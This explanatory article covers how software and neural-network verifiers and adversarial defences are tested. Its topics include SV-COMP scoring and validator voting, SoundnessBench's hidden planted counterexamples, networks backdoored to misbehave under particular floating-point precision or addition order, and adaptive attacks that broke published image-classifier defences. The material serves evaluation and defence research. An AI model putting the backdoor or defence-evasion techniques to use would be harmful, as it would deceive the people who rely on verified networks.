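This rule can affect the ranking. According to Beyer and Strejček, ESBMC-kind gave 9,729 right answers in the 2026 category on whether a program can reach an error state, but no validator confirmed the witnesses for 2,456 of them. CPAchecker won with 8,418 right answers, of which 365 were unconfirmed. The figures don't show whether ESBMC-kind's witnesses were poor or the validators were too weak to check them. The organisers put some of the responsibility on the verifiers. In 2026 they cut the time for checking a correctness witness from 15 minutes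 to 5, to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original problem is to solve.

For many programs, SV-COMP can't yet require correctness witnesses. The witness formats don't cover properties such as memory safety, and the competition doesn't support correctness witnesses for error-state tasks that involve arrays or floating-point numbers. In those categories, a verifier earns two points just by agreeing with the expected result, and only the penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing.

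### Thirty-two points for a wrong proof

A verifier earns 2 points for a right proof and loses 32 for a wrong one, so it gains only if more than about 94% of its proofs are right. A verifier that gave 1,000 right proofs and 60 wrong ones would earn 2,000 points and lose 1,920, for a score of 80. It would rank below a verifier that gave 41 right proofs and answered "unknown" to everything else, which would score 82.

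If a right answer earns *r* points and a wrong one loses *c*, answering raises a tool's expected score when the probability of being right exceeds *c*/(*r* + *c*). According to Beyer's *Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP)* (2012), the first competition had much lower penalties. A tool lost 4 points for a wrong proof and 2 for a false alarm, so it needed to be right only two-thirds of the time to break even. Proofs earned more than bug reports because the organisers expected proving correctness to be harder than finding errors. Wrong answers lost more points than right ones earned so that one right answer could not make up for a wrong one and a tool that always gave the same answer would be at a disadvantage.

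Whether a tool that calls every program correct is at a disadvantage depends on the mix of programs. The results of SV-COMP (2026) list 11,308 correct programs and 3,067 faulty ones in the error-state category. If it needed no witnesses, such a tool would earn 22,616 points for the correct programs. Under the 2012 penalties it would lose 12,268 points for the faulty ones and finish with 10,348. Under the present penalties it would lose 98,144 and finish with −75,528. The organisers raised the penalties over the years as verifiers became more accurate. The annual competition for neural-network verifiers also penalises wrong answers heavily.

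Even with the present penalties, guessing can earn a high score when almost all the programs are correct. SV-COMP has a subcategory on integer overflow (numbers that grow too large for their storage) in programs with several threads. Of its 668 programs, 660 are free of overflow, and correctness witnesses there don't yet count towards the score. A tool that answered "no overflow" every time, without reading any code, would have scored 2 × 660 − 32 × 8 = 1,064 points out of 1,328. Only two verifiers did better, iekke with 1,158 and Deagle with 1,150. Nothing suggests that any entrant did this. For such a tool to score zero or less, at least one program in seventeen would have to be faulty, and in this subcategory only about one in eighty is.

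The same results include an extreme case of false alarms. The program checker Infer scored −131,447 in the error-state category, where the maximum is 23,331. One subcategory consists of 6,789 correct programs, so a tool can lose points there only by raising false alarms, at 16 points each. Infer scored −104,028 on it, so it must have raised at least 6,502 false alarms. No team currently maintains Infer's entry, and nobody had adapted it to the 2026 competition, so the score may reflect a neglected setup as much as the tool itself.

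The penalty for a mistake also depends on the size of the subcategory. To stop the largest subcategories from dominating, SV-COMP divides each subcategory's score by its number of tasks, adds up the results and multiplies the sum by the average number of tasks per subcategory. In the error-state category, that average is about 1,027. A verifier therefore loses 32/49 × 1,027, or about 670 points, for a wrong proof in the smallest subcategory, which has 49 tasks, and about 2.4 points for a false alarm in the largest. CPAchecker won the category by 1,829 points, so it would have lost the gold medal if it had given three wrong proofs in the smallest subcategory.

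A verifier can make quite a few mistakes and still win a medal at SV-COMP. In the 2026 category for programs with several threads, iekke took third place with 22 wrong proofs and 44 false alarms. If SV-COMP disqualified tools for one wrong answer, as the SAT Competition does, all three overall medallists would have been disqualified. UAutomizer, the winner, had seven false alarms and three wrong proofs, CPAchecker had four false alarms, and Symbiotic had two false alarms and three wrong proofs. But disqualification is easier to justify when a checked certificate shows which answer is right. SV-COMP relies on people for its expected results, and they sometimes make mistakes, so a strict rule could disqualify a verifier for a correct answer.

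### Who checks the validators?

A validator is also a program that analyses other programs, so it can be wrong. A 2022 case study found that validators had much room for improvement, and SV-COMP has ranked them in a separate track since 2023. In 2026 that track used 229,118 witnesses that verifiers had produced for C programs.

To score a validator, the organisers need to know which witnesses are good. If a verifier called a faulty program correct, its correctness witness must be wrong, and a validator should reject it. But a right answer can also come with a bad witness, and nobody can inspect 200,000 witnesses by hand. For witnesses that accompany right answers, the organisers let the validators vote. If at least two validators give a verdict and at least 75% of them agree, the majority verdict becomes the expected result. Two or three validators therefore have to be unanimous, while three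 out of four is enough. If developers convince the community that a vote went wrong, the organisers remove the task.

Voting can't catch a mistake that all the validators share, and shared code makes such mistakes more likely. In 2026, SV-COMP ran a trial category for correctness witnesses of multithreaded programs. Only three validators had nonzero scores (SV-COMP, 2026). UGemCutter got all 7,308 points, UAutomizer got 7,291 and Goblint got 764. UGemCutter and UAutomizer both come from the University of Freiburg and use the same framework, Ultimate. These two tools probably determined the expected result for most of the witnesses, so their high scores mainly measure how often they agree with each other.

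Voting can also penalise a correct validator if it is the only one to notice a flaw and three others outvote it. Disputed witnesses are excluded from scoring, although they may be the most informative ones. Among violation witnesses in the newer formats, about 40% were void in 2026. Beyer and Strejček acknowledge that the counts of wrong verdicts may not be completely objective. The method also conflicts with a principle in *12th Competition on Software Verification* (Beyer, 2023) that organisers should be able to compute a tool's score from that tool's results alone. Under voting, a validator's score can change because another validator enters the competition.

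The organisers therefore added witnesses made by hand, for which they know the right verdict. There were 103 of them in 2025, the first year, according to Beyer and Strejček (2025), in *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation*, and 135 in 2026. Of these, 117 were violation witnesses, and the five validators scored as follows:

| Validator | Score on the 117 handcrafted witnesses (maximum 176) |
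|---|---|
| Witch | 163 |
| Theta | 24 |
| CPAchecker | −113 |
| MetaVal | −340 |
| UAutomizer | −492 |

UAutomizer's result is surprising because it had won the overflow category for the same type of witness, with 11,196 of 12,080 points and only one recorded error. The two sets test different abilities. In the overflow category, 9,496 of the 9,664 witnesses were good, so validators rarely had to reject one. Of the 117 handcrafted witnesses, 68 were bad. The handcrafted set may also use features of the format that verifiers seldom produce. It exposed a weakness that thousands of ordinary witnesses had not. This small stress benchmark for validators strongly affects the ranking because SV-COMP adjusts validators' scores for category size too. The 117 witnesses count for one sixth of the overall result for violation witnesses in the newer formats, as much as the 19,560 in the error-state category.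 UAutomizer lost about 22,600 points on them. It finished with 972, behind Theta's 4,665, and missed the bronze medal.

### Seven practice runs

SV-COMP 2026 was the largest so far, with 74 verifiers and 20 validators. One complete run of all the verifiers took 1,069,940 executions and nine years of processor time on a cluster of 168 machines. Checking the witnesses took another 24 million executions.

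The competition's main weakness as a stress test is that its tasks are public. During a training phase, teams submit their verifiers, the organisers run them on the competition tasks and publish the results, and the teams fix what went wrong and submit again. The organisers freeze the set of tasks about two weeks before this phase ends, and the final evaluation uses the same tasks. The 2026 training phase took 7.5 million verifier runs, about seven times as many as the final evaluation.

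Beyer (2024), in *State of the Art in Software Verification and Witness Validation*, calls this openness "necessary due to the complexity of the C language". C has no clear formal definition of what every program means, so experts can disagree about whether a program is faulty. When teams see the tasks in advance, they can report mistakes in the expected results before these affect the ranking. Some problems still surface late. In the 2026 category for programs with several threads, the organisers left out 53 tasks as void, 44 of them about data races, in which threads access the same memory without coordination. The organisers also keep the tasks public so that researchers can use them as a standard collection.

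The SAT Competition can surprise its entrants with new formulas because a proof or a solution settles each case without an answer key. SV-COMP has no equally reliable certificates, so people have to agree on the answers first, and the competing teams are best able to check them.

A public benchmark still shows where verifiers fail to reach an answer. Even after teams had practiced on the tasks, the winner of the error-state category earned points on only 8,053 of 14,375. The counts of wrong answers are harder to interpret, because teams had months to find and fix their errors on these tasks. An aircraft maker therefore can't use UAutomizer's ten wrong answers out of about 17,300 to estimate how often the tool would be wrong about the company's own software.

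In 2012 the organisers tested one way verifiers might exploit advance knowledge. File names revealed the answers, since faulty programs had words such as "BUG" or "unsafe" in theirs. Beyer renamed every file, function and variable, ran all the verifiers again and got the same results. Renaming would expose a tool that relies on names, as Deagle later did, but not one whose settings happen to suit the structure of these programs.

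### Fuzzing solvers and compilers

Researchers use fuzzing to find errors that teams have not already corrected. They generate new inputs automatically and look for ones that make a tool crash or answer wrongly. In *Automated Testing and Debugging of SAT and QBF Solvers*, Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere (2010) fuzzed SAT solvers and QBF solvers, which handle formulas with "for all" and "there exists". They found crashes, invalid solutions and wrong verdicts. A failing formula can be too long for a developer to understand, so they also used programs that shorten it by deleting parts while preserving the failure.

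Random inputs don't come with known answers, and one remedy is to construct inputs that do. In *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020) did this for SMT solvers, which extend SAT to formulas about numbers, text and other data, by combining existing formulas in a way that preserves the answer. For example, "*x* > 3" and "*y* < 2" are both satisfiable. If *z* stands for *x* + *y*, then *x* equals *z* − *y*, and replacing *x* in the first formula gives the combined formula "*z* − *y* > 3 and *y* < 2". This must be satisfiable, because any values that worked for *x* and *y* still work, with *z* as their sum. A solver that reports "unsatisfiable" is therefore wrong, and testers can tell without consulting a second solver.

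In four months, this method found 45 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4, two of the leading SMT solvers. Of these, 29 affected soundness, meaning the solver could give a wrong verdict. The developers fixed 41 of the 45. These bugs also matter for software verification, because many verifiers pass their hardest questions to an SMT solver. Beyer and Strejček list Z3 among the components that several of the 2026 tools share. If Z3 gives a wrong verdict, several verifiers or validators may repeat the error, and a vote among them will not reveal it.

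Voting worked better for compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a processor. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, which generates random C programs. Csmith avoids constructs whose meaning the language leaves undefined, so each program should produce the same output whichever correct compiler is used. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their output. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others, but they never saw a majority of compilers agree on a wrong result. Independent teams had written many of these compilers, so their errors were less likely to coincide than those of validators that share a framework.

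One of the compilers was CompCert, much of which its developers had proved correct. Csmith found errors in the unproved parts of CompCert but none in its verified middle section, although it had found bugs in that section of all the other compilers. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith could no longer find wrong-code errors in CompCert's development version. This is good evidence that the proofs kept errors out of the verified code, though Csmith can only find errors that its generated programs trigger.

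### RERS and answers by construction

The RERS challenge (Rigorous Examination of Reactive Systems) applies the idea of built-in answers to whole programs. A reactive system keeps responding to inputs, such as a lift controller. The organisers start from a small model whose properties they know, and a generator expands it into a long, confusing program through steps that preserve those properties. The organisers therefore know which errors the program can reach, while contestants see only the code. Contestants work on their own computers, may combine tools and manual analysis, and send in their answers.

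Unlike SV-COMP's organisers, the RERS organisers can therefore produce new problems for each edition without asking anyone to agree on the answers, and can adjust the size and difficulty of the programs. SV-COMP has adopted programs from past RERS challenges, and its verifiers' scores on them still differ widely. In 2026, one subcategory of 1,263 such tasks was worth up to 2,046 points. CPAchecker scored 1,216, the best of the ranked tools. Symbiotic, which came third overall, scored 284, and Mopsa, which won the category for real software systems, scored 0.

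The expected answers are only as reliable as the generator. If one of its steps accidentally changes a property, the organisers will mark right answers as wrong. Generated programs also tend to resemble one another, so a team that studies old problems may do well on new ones by recognising patterns in the generator's output.

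## How are neural-network verifiers tested when nobody knows the right answer?

Researchers have started to test neural-network verifiers on problems built around known answers, as the RERS organisers do with their programs. They do this because the hardest questions about a neural network have neither a known answer nor a certificate.

A typical question concerns a network that classifies images by computing a score for each class and picking the class with the highest score. A verifier tries to prove that small changes to an image cannot change this choice. For an image *x*₀ with correct class *y*, it has to show that *f*ᵧ(*x*) is greater than *f*ₖ(*x*) for every other class *k* and every image *x* within distance ε of *x*₀, where *f*ₖ(*x*) is the score of class *k* on image *x*. Being within distance ε usually means that no pixel value differs by more than ε, so the allowed images form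 a box around *x*₀. If the proof succeeds, the network is robust at *x*₀. An image in the box that gets a different class is a counterexample.

Nobody can try every possible image. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can stay the same or go up or down by one brightness level, there are more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ possible images.

Most verifiers start with an attack, a quick search that repeatedly nudges the image in whatever direction most reduces the correct class's lead. If the attack finds no misclassified image, the verifier calculates, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each neuron's value for every image in the box. If these ranges show that the correct class always scores highest, the network is robust. If they are too wide to show this, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again, until it succeeds or runs out of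 time.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking the answer "robust" would take a proof, and most verifiers don't produce one. So when attacks find nothing and most verifiers run out of time, the right answer is unknown. These are also the instances on which a better verifier could outperform the others.

### A perfect score in 2023

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared these tools every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and no answer scores 0. By the same calculation as for SV-COMP, answering raises a tool's expected score only if the answer is more than about 94% likely to be correct.

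The penalty works only if the organisers can tell which answers are incorrect. When tools disagree, a tool that reports a counterexample must supply it, and the organisers run the network on it. If the network outputs the wrong class, every tool that returned "robust" loses 150 points. Otherwise, the organisers accept "robust" as the correct answer. A tool that wrongly returns "robust" is therefore penalised only if another entrant finds a counterexample.

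In 2023 no entrant did so on a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network that is hard to verify. The verifier Marabou reported verifying all the instances. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

The benchmark's design had made such an error hard to catch. The team behind a rival verifier, α,β-CROWN, had proposed the benchmark and made it challenging by removing every instance that a basic verification method could already prove. They also removed every instance on which a strong attack found a counterexample, though these were the most likely to expose a verifier that wrongly reported "robust". For a different benchmark, based on CIFAR-100 images, the same team kept some instances with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to help identify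 unsound results.

### Planting counterexamples that attacks miss

Known counterexamples of that kind are easy to find, so they don't test a verifier very hard. Its opening attack will usually find them, and the verifier will answer correctly without ever using the part of its code that constructs proofs. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that attacks miss. Researchers who test auditing tools for language models also plant faults on purpose, but Zhou and colleagues had to hide theirs from a very capable search. They built each network in four steps:

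1. They generated 20 random inputs with random labels, spaced so that the boxes around them did not overlap. For 10 of these inputs, they picked a random point close to a corner of the box to serve as the planted counterexample, with the wrong label as its target.
2. They trained the network with a loss (a measure of error that training tries to reduce) made of two parts. The first part penalises the network unless it gives the planted points the wrong class, by a small margin.
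3. The second part is adversarial training. In every round an attack searches all 20 boxes, and the network learns to classify whatever the attack finds correctly.
4. After training, they ran much stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 random starting points and 5,000 steps from each. They kept a planted counterexample only if none of these attacks found any counterexample in its box.

The two parts of the loss conflict, since one creates mistakes and the other removes them. Attacks easily find the planted points when the wrong class leads by a large margin, so the first part stops increasing the lead once it reaches 0.01. Training on only the latest attack results also failed, because the network did not retain what it had learned from earlier ones. In a test on one network design, attacks found every planted counterexample until the researchers trained the network on attack results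 from many previous rounds, up to 300 in the final version.

The final benchmark has 26 networks and 260 planted counterexamples, 206 of which are hidden. In one network that Zhou and colleagues examined, the planted points were on average only 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified point, in a box that extends 0.5 in each direction. The other 260 instances have no planted counterexample. Without them, a developer would know that "robust" is always wrong and could program the verifier never to return it.

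Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, one of them in two versions, and three made false claims:

- The 2023 version of Marabou called 19 of the 20 transformer instances with hidden counterexamples robust. It made the same mistake on 10 instances from a network that uses the tanh function. The developers suspected a problem in how Marabou works with the solver Gurobi, but the cause remains unknown.
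- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each made up to 10 false claims, depending on their settings, all on networks with average pooling.

An average-pooling layer slides a window over an image and replaces the values in each window with their average. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both calculate their ranges with a library called auto_LiRPA, which treated every window as moving by exactly its own width, so that windows never overlapped. On networks with overlapping windows, the library calculated wrong ranges without warning. SoundnessBench exposed the error, and the library's developers have since fixed it. Comparing α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT would not have revealed it, because both used the same faulty code, as can happen with software verifiers that rely on the same SMT solver. Two of the SoundnessBench researchers, Huan Zhang and Keyi Shen, were also on the α,β-CROWN team in 2025.

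The benchmark can miss smaller errors in a verifier. To test its sensitivity, Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke two verifiers by shrinking the input box and the ranges the verifiers calculated. On the four networks in this experiment, they had to shrink these by 26% to 50% before a verifier produced even one false claim. When they instead made the verifiers skip some of the smaller cases, they had to skip about 40% of them to get a false claim.

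SoundnessBench can also find only errors in how verifiers handle the features its networks contain. Sixteen of the 26 networks use only fully connected layers, convolutions (small filters applied across an image) and the function ReLU, and no verifier made a false claim about any of these 16. In 2025, VNN-COMP included a version of SoundnessBench built from just these parts, so most of the tools could run it. That version would not have triggered any of the errors that the original found. It also has no ordinary instances, so "robust" is always the wrong answer.

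### Networks that are robust by design

A verifier that never answers "robust" makes no false claims on SoundnessBench, but it is useless. To measure how much a verifier can prove, testers need hard instances known to be robust. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) describes nine ways to construct them.

One construction uses pairs of neurons with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose *x* can be anything from −1 to 1, and two neurons compute ReLU(0.1 + *x*) and ReLU(0.1 − *x*). The numbers inside the brackets always add to 0.2, so at least one of them is 0.1 or more. If the correct class's score is the larger of the two outputs and every other class scores 0, the correct class always wins. But a verifier that calculates each neuron's range separately finds that either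 output can be 0, so it can't rule out both being 0 at once. To prove robustness, it has to account for the connection between the neurons or split the problem into cases. Testers can make the problem harder by adding more pairs, without changing the answer.

Another construction calculates the exact distance at which a network's answer first changes, then asks about a box slightly smaller than that. In a third, each layer shrinks any difference between two inputs, so a small change at the start has almost no effect at the end. Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 instances. These are the numbers of correct answers in four of the nine families:

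| Family | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired neurons | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | not supported |
| Box close to the exact limit | 31 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
| Shrinking layers | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Polynomial networks | 22 | 16 | 11 | 0 | not supported | not supported |

The family with shrinking layers does not show which verifier can prove more. The other families produce different winners. α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP in 2025 and nnenum came sixth of seven, but nnenum solved more of the instances close to the limit than α,β-CROWN did.

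For polynomial networks, whose scores are polynomials of the input, Troxell and colleagues also ran the kind of experiment Hooker wanted. They changed one setting at a time and gave α,β-CROWN five instances at each value. It solved all five at every degree up to 16, four at degree 18, three at 20 and two at 22. Increasing the input from 50 numbers to 300 did not change how many it solved. Five instances per setting is a small sample, but developers now know that degree matters far more than input size.

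Several verifiers also reported counterexamples for networks that have none. Most of these errors came from rounding. For example, several verifiers failed when the box was 99.9% of the exact limit. Troxell and colleagues then made boxes slightly larger than the limit, so that a counterexample had to exist, and one popular verifier reported that some of these networks were robust. It mishandled questions of the form "can class A or class B or class C overtake the correct one?" Its developers have corrected the error.

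Despite the word "provably", some of the labels have not been proved. For the 22 polynomial instances, the researchers searched each box for a change of class from 50 random starting points and accepted the instance if they found none. This is good evidence of robustness, but the search resembles the attacks that SoundnessBench's counterexamples were built to escape.

SAT solving also supplies known answers. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark, part of VNN-COMP in 2025, translates 100 random 3-SAT formulas into small networks. A network has a counterexample exactly when its formula is satisfiable, and half of the formulas are.

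ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, makes existing instances harder without changing their answers. If the number going into a ReLU neuron is always positive, the neuron passes it on unchanged, and a verifier never has to consider the case where the output is zero. ReluSplitter rewrites the network so that fewer neurons are this predictable. For example, a neuron whose input *z* is always between 1 and 3 can be replaced by two neurons, because *z* equals 2 + ReLU(*z* − 2) − ReLU(2 − *z*). Each of the new neurons is sometimes zero and sometimes not, so the verifier has more cases to consider.

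The original instance and the harder one must have the same answer, even if nobody knows what it is. If a verifier reports that one network is robust but gives a counterexample for the other, testers can tell that it has made a mistake without knowing which answer is wrong.

### The same network on two computers

The rewritten network equals the original in exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 2²⁴ (16,777,216) is 2²⁴ + 2. A computer that adds 1 to 2²⁴ therefore gets 2²⁴ again, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. A neural network adds long lists of numbers, and the order depends on the processor, the software and even how many images the computer handles at once.

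*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that verifiers analyze the network as a mathematical function when they should analyze the program that a company runs. Even if a verifier is sound for the function, its guarantee may fail for the program.

To demonstrate this, they took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a neuron that calculates a sum like the one above. If the result indicates a particular kind of computer, a backdoor changes the network's answers. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. In another, the backdoor depended on the order in which the numbers were added. On a graphics processor with the PyTorch software, that version's accuracy was 0.11% when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten at a time.

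Szász and colleagues then used eight verifiers, in ten configurations, to check whether the altered networks were robust on 100 images. Every configuration missed the backdoor that reacts to precision. Three other backdoors react to the order of addition. All ten configurations detected the easiest of these, four detected the next, and none detected the hardest. But the hardest never activated in any of the eight computing environments the researchers tried, so for now it is a theoretical danger.

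These networks show what a malicious supplier could do, but they provide little evidence of how often an honestly built network would behave differently from its proof. In an honestly built network, rounding normally changes the scores only slightly, which matters when two classes are almost tied. Szász and colleagues don't offer a verifier that solves the problem. They think one would need exact information about how the computer running the network rounds and in what order it adds, and would work best if that order never changed.

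### A tolerance of one millionth

Near-ties caused trouble in VNN-COMP 2025 without any malicious supplier. In a message to participants, Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, explained that some counterexamples worked on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore calculated the results twice. In one version, a counterexample counted only if the network really gave a wrong answer on the organisers' computer. In the other, it also counted if it fell short by no more than 0.000001. The number of incorrect results in the main track changed as follows:

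| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The tools gave the same answers both times. With the tolerance, the organisers accepted more counterexamples and so marked more "robust" answers as wrong. Neither column is a reliable count of real errors. Without a tolerance, the organisers may reject a counterexample that works on the computer where a tool found it, but a tolerance may lead them to accept a counterexample against a network that is only just robust and penalise every tool that correctly proved it robust.

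SobolBox has by far the largest numbers because it doesn't prove anything. It samples many inputs, searches around the most promising ones and, if it finds no counterexample, reports that none exists. Its own description calls this answer "high-confidence but unsound". Without the tolerance, the organisers counted 1,122 of these answers as correct. SobolBox came third by that count, ahead of PyRAT, which constructs proofs and got credit for 1,074. Many of SobolBox's answers are probably true, but the burden-of-proof rule gives a good guess the same 10 points as a proof.

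The penalties put SobolBox in last place, but they seem weaker than their point values suggest. The tolerance turned 382 of its correct answers into incorrect ones, a difference of 160 points each. VNN-COMP rescales the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. On that scale, the change should have lowered SobolBox's total by more than 200 points, but it fell only from 593.3 to 529.0. The most likely explanation is that a tool's score on a single benchmark can't fall below zero. If so, a tool that has already reached zero on a benchmark can keep guessing there without losing points.

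The tolerance hardly affected the ranking. α,β-CROWN won under both tolerances, and only NNV and nnenum, in fifth and sixth place, swapped positions. The choice of tolerance matters much more for measuring how often a tool is wrong.

### Contestants vote on the benchmarks

The teams that enter VNN-COMP also vote on which benchmarks to use. In 2025, a benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it, and the extended track if it got fewer votes but at least one. Sixteen benchmarks entered the regular track and nine entered the extended track. The nine include ReluSplitter, the vision transformers and the largest network in the competition, with 138 million parameters.

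A team has a reason to vote against a benchmark that its tool handles badly or can't run. Kaulen and colleagues don't report how individual teams voted, so we can't tell from their account whether any did this. Two awkward tests, SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU, still made the regular track.

Teams can also propose benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed at least seven of the 25, one of them with outside collaborators. For three of these, it removed instances that a basic version of its own method could solve, which left instances that were harder for that method. Organizers also have tools in the competition. VNN-COMP lists Taylor Johnson and Stanley Bak as general chairs for 2026, and in 2025 they belonged to the teams behind NNV and nnenum. Those tools finished near the bottom, so there is no sign that they benefited.

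A more serious weakness is that the 2025 rules made no use of the answers the organisers knew. Every instance in SoundnessBench has a counterexample, but a verifier that reported one as robust would still have earned 10 points unless another entrant found the counterexample, which the benchmark's designers had made as hard as they could. Kaulen and colleagues write that the organisers will explore using known answers as ground truth, and that in the longer term they want verifiers to supply proofs, as SAT solvers already do. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) promised procedures similar to those of previous years and mentioned neither change.

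## What changes when the tester attacks a defence it has studied?

Exact methods for proving robustness don't scale to large networks, so researchers who want to protect a large image classifier usually build a defence and then attack it. The defence may change how the network learns, or clean or filter its input images. The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test images the network still classifies correctly after an attack searches the box around each one. A high figure can mean that the network is robust or that the attack was weak.

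A fixed set of attacks tends to make a defence look better than it is. Suppose a company tests a chatbot filter on 500 messages that got forbidden answers out of earlier models. A filter that stored those messages and blocked only exact copies would score 100% but stop no other attack. Few builders would do this on purpose, but many train or tune a defence on known attacks, which can have a similar effect. New test cases work well for SAT solvers but only partly solve this problem, because an attacker deliberately looks for an input that a particular defence misses, whereas a chip maker's formula is hard by accident. Testers imitate such an attacker by studying how a defence works and designing an attack against it, which is called an adaptive attack.

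### Nine defences from 2018

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which lists how a small change to each pixel would affect the correct class's lead. Some defences make the gradient useless without making the network more robust. The standard attacks then fail, even though the box still contains images that the network gets wrong.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers accepted by that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. The papers reported robustness even against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the nine defences relied on useless gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. Three of the cases show what the original researchers had left out:

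| Defence | What its designers left untested | Robust accuracy they reported | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing and padding the image at random | An attack that allows for many random choices at once, which they called "computationally impossible" | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning the image with a second network | An attack on the cleaning step and the classifier together | 46% | 9% |
| Coarser encoding of pixel values, with adversarial training | A stronger attack than the one they had devised themselves | 80% | 30% |

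The third defence's designers already had a warning sign in their own results. Images made to fool a different network had reduced its accuracy to 67%, while their direct attack, with full access, left it at 80%. An attacker with full access can do everything that one without it can, so the direct attack should have reduced accuracy to 67% or lower.

Adversarial training (training on the images that an attack finds) held up better without the new pixel encoding. A version by Madry and colleagues still classified 47% of the images correctly, compared with only 30% for the combination. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for the Madry version by its designers. One failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works, but adversarial training has now survived many attempts to break it.

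### Thirteen defences from 2020

Researchers responded by testing their defences harder. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defences came with an adaptive test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet its attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen recent defences it tested, which came from three leading conferences. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without considering how to change it for the new one.

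One of the thirteen defences, called k-winners-take-all, destroys the gradient on purpose. Its designers reported 50% robust accuracy for a version with adversarial training, and the new attack reduced this to 0.16%. The designers had run their own attacks for only 20 to 40 steps without repeating them, and had left out attacks that query the network without using its gradient. Another defence classifies images by combining many networks, and its accuracy fell from 57% to under 5%. A third defence, a detector, caught none of the new attacks, although its designers expected it to catch 71.4% of attacks.

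The designers of the many-network defence had also misread one of their own results. They reported nearly 40% accuracy even when an attack could change every pixel by half the full brightness range. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every picture into the same grey square. The network has to give all these squares the same answer, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time, and 40% accuracy meant that the attack was failing. The designers had plotted accuracy against the size of the change and taken the falling curve as evidence of robustness.

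Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so their success against all thirteen can't be used to estimate how many defences of the time would have failed. But they settled on the list before attacking and reported every case. All but one group of designers replied, and all who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. But a program that runs the same strong attacks on every defence can still catch many poor evaluations. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced such a program, AutoAttack, and recommended it as a minimum test. It combines four attacks that need no tuning, and counts an image as broken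 if any of them succeeds. Using different attacks helps because one can miss a weakness that another finds. On one network, whose designers had reported 31.4% accuracy under attack, the first attack left accuracy at 89.48% and two others reduced it to zero.

Croce and Hein tried AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. For 49 networks that make no random choices, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and the difference was more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. In the exception, the two results differed by 0.03 points, and the original paper had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed much more computation.

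Some of these corrections reversed the ranking of defences. The paper on one 2019 defence reported 66.9%, compared with the 47.04% reported for Madry and colleagues' adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the newer defence scored 26.93% and adversarial training 44.04%.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, made AutoAttack the standard test for a public leaderboard. They run it themselves on the networks that researchers submit, so builders don't grade their own work. They exclude three kinds of defence that often make attacks fail without adding robustness:

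- networks whose gradient is zero
- networks that make random choices
- networks that solve an optimisation problem for every image

These rules could exclude a good idea, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias. They preferred a narrower leaderboard with reliable figures.

AutoAttack is a fixed test, so new defences could overfit to it, as earlier defences did to earlier attacks. RobustBench therefore invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and reports both the AutoAttack result and the lowest accuracy anyone has found. AutoAttack also prints a warning if its only gradient-free attack, which runs last, lowers accuracy by more than a further 0.2 percentage points.

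Croce and colleagues developed this warning after testing a version of k-winners-take-all. Its designers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack, the standard test, lowered this to 18.5%, and running the gradient-free attack 30 times instead of once lowered it to 7.4%. The standard test had therefore corrected most of the error, but its estimate was still much too high. On another version of the defence, Tramèr and colleagues' tailored attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

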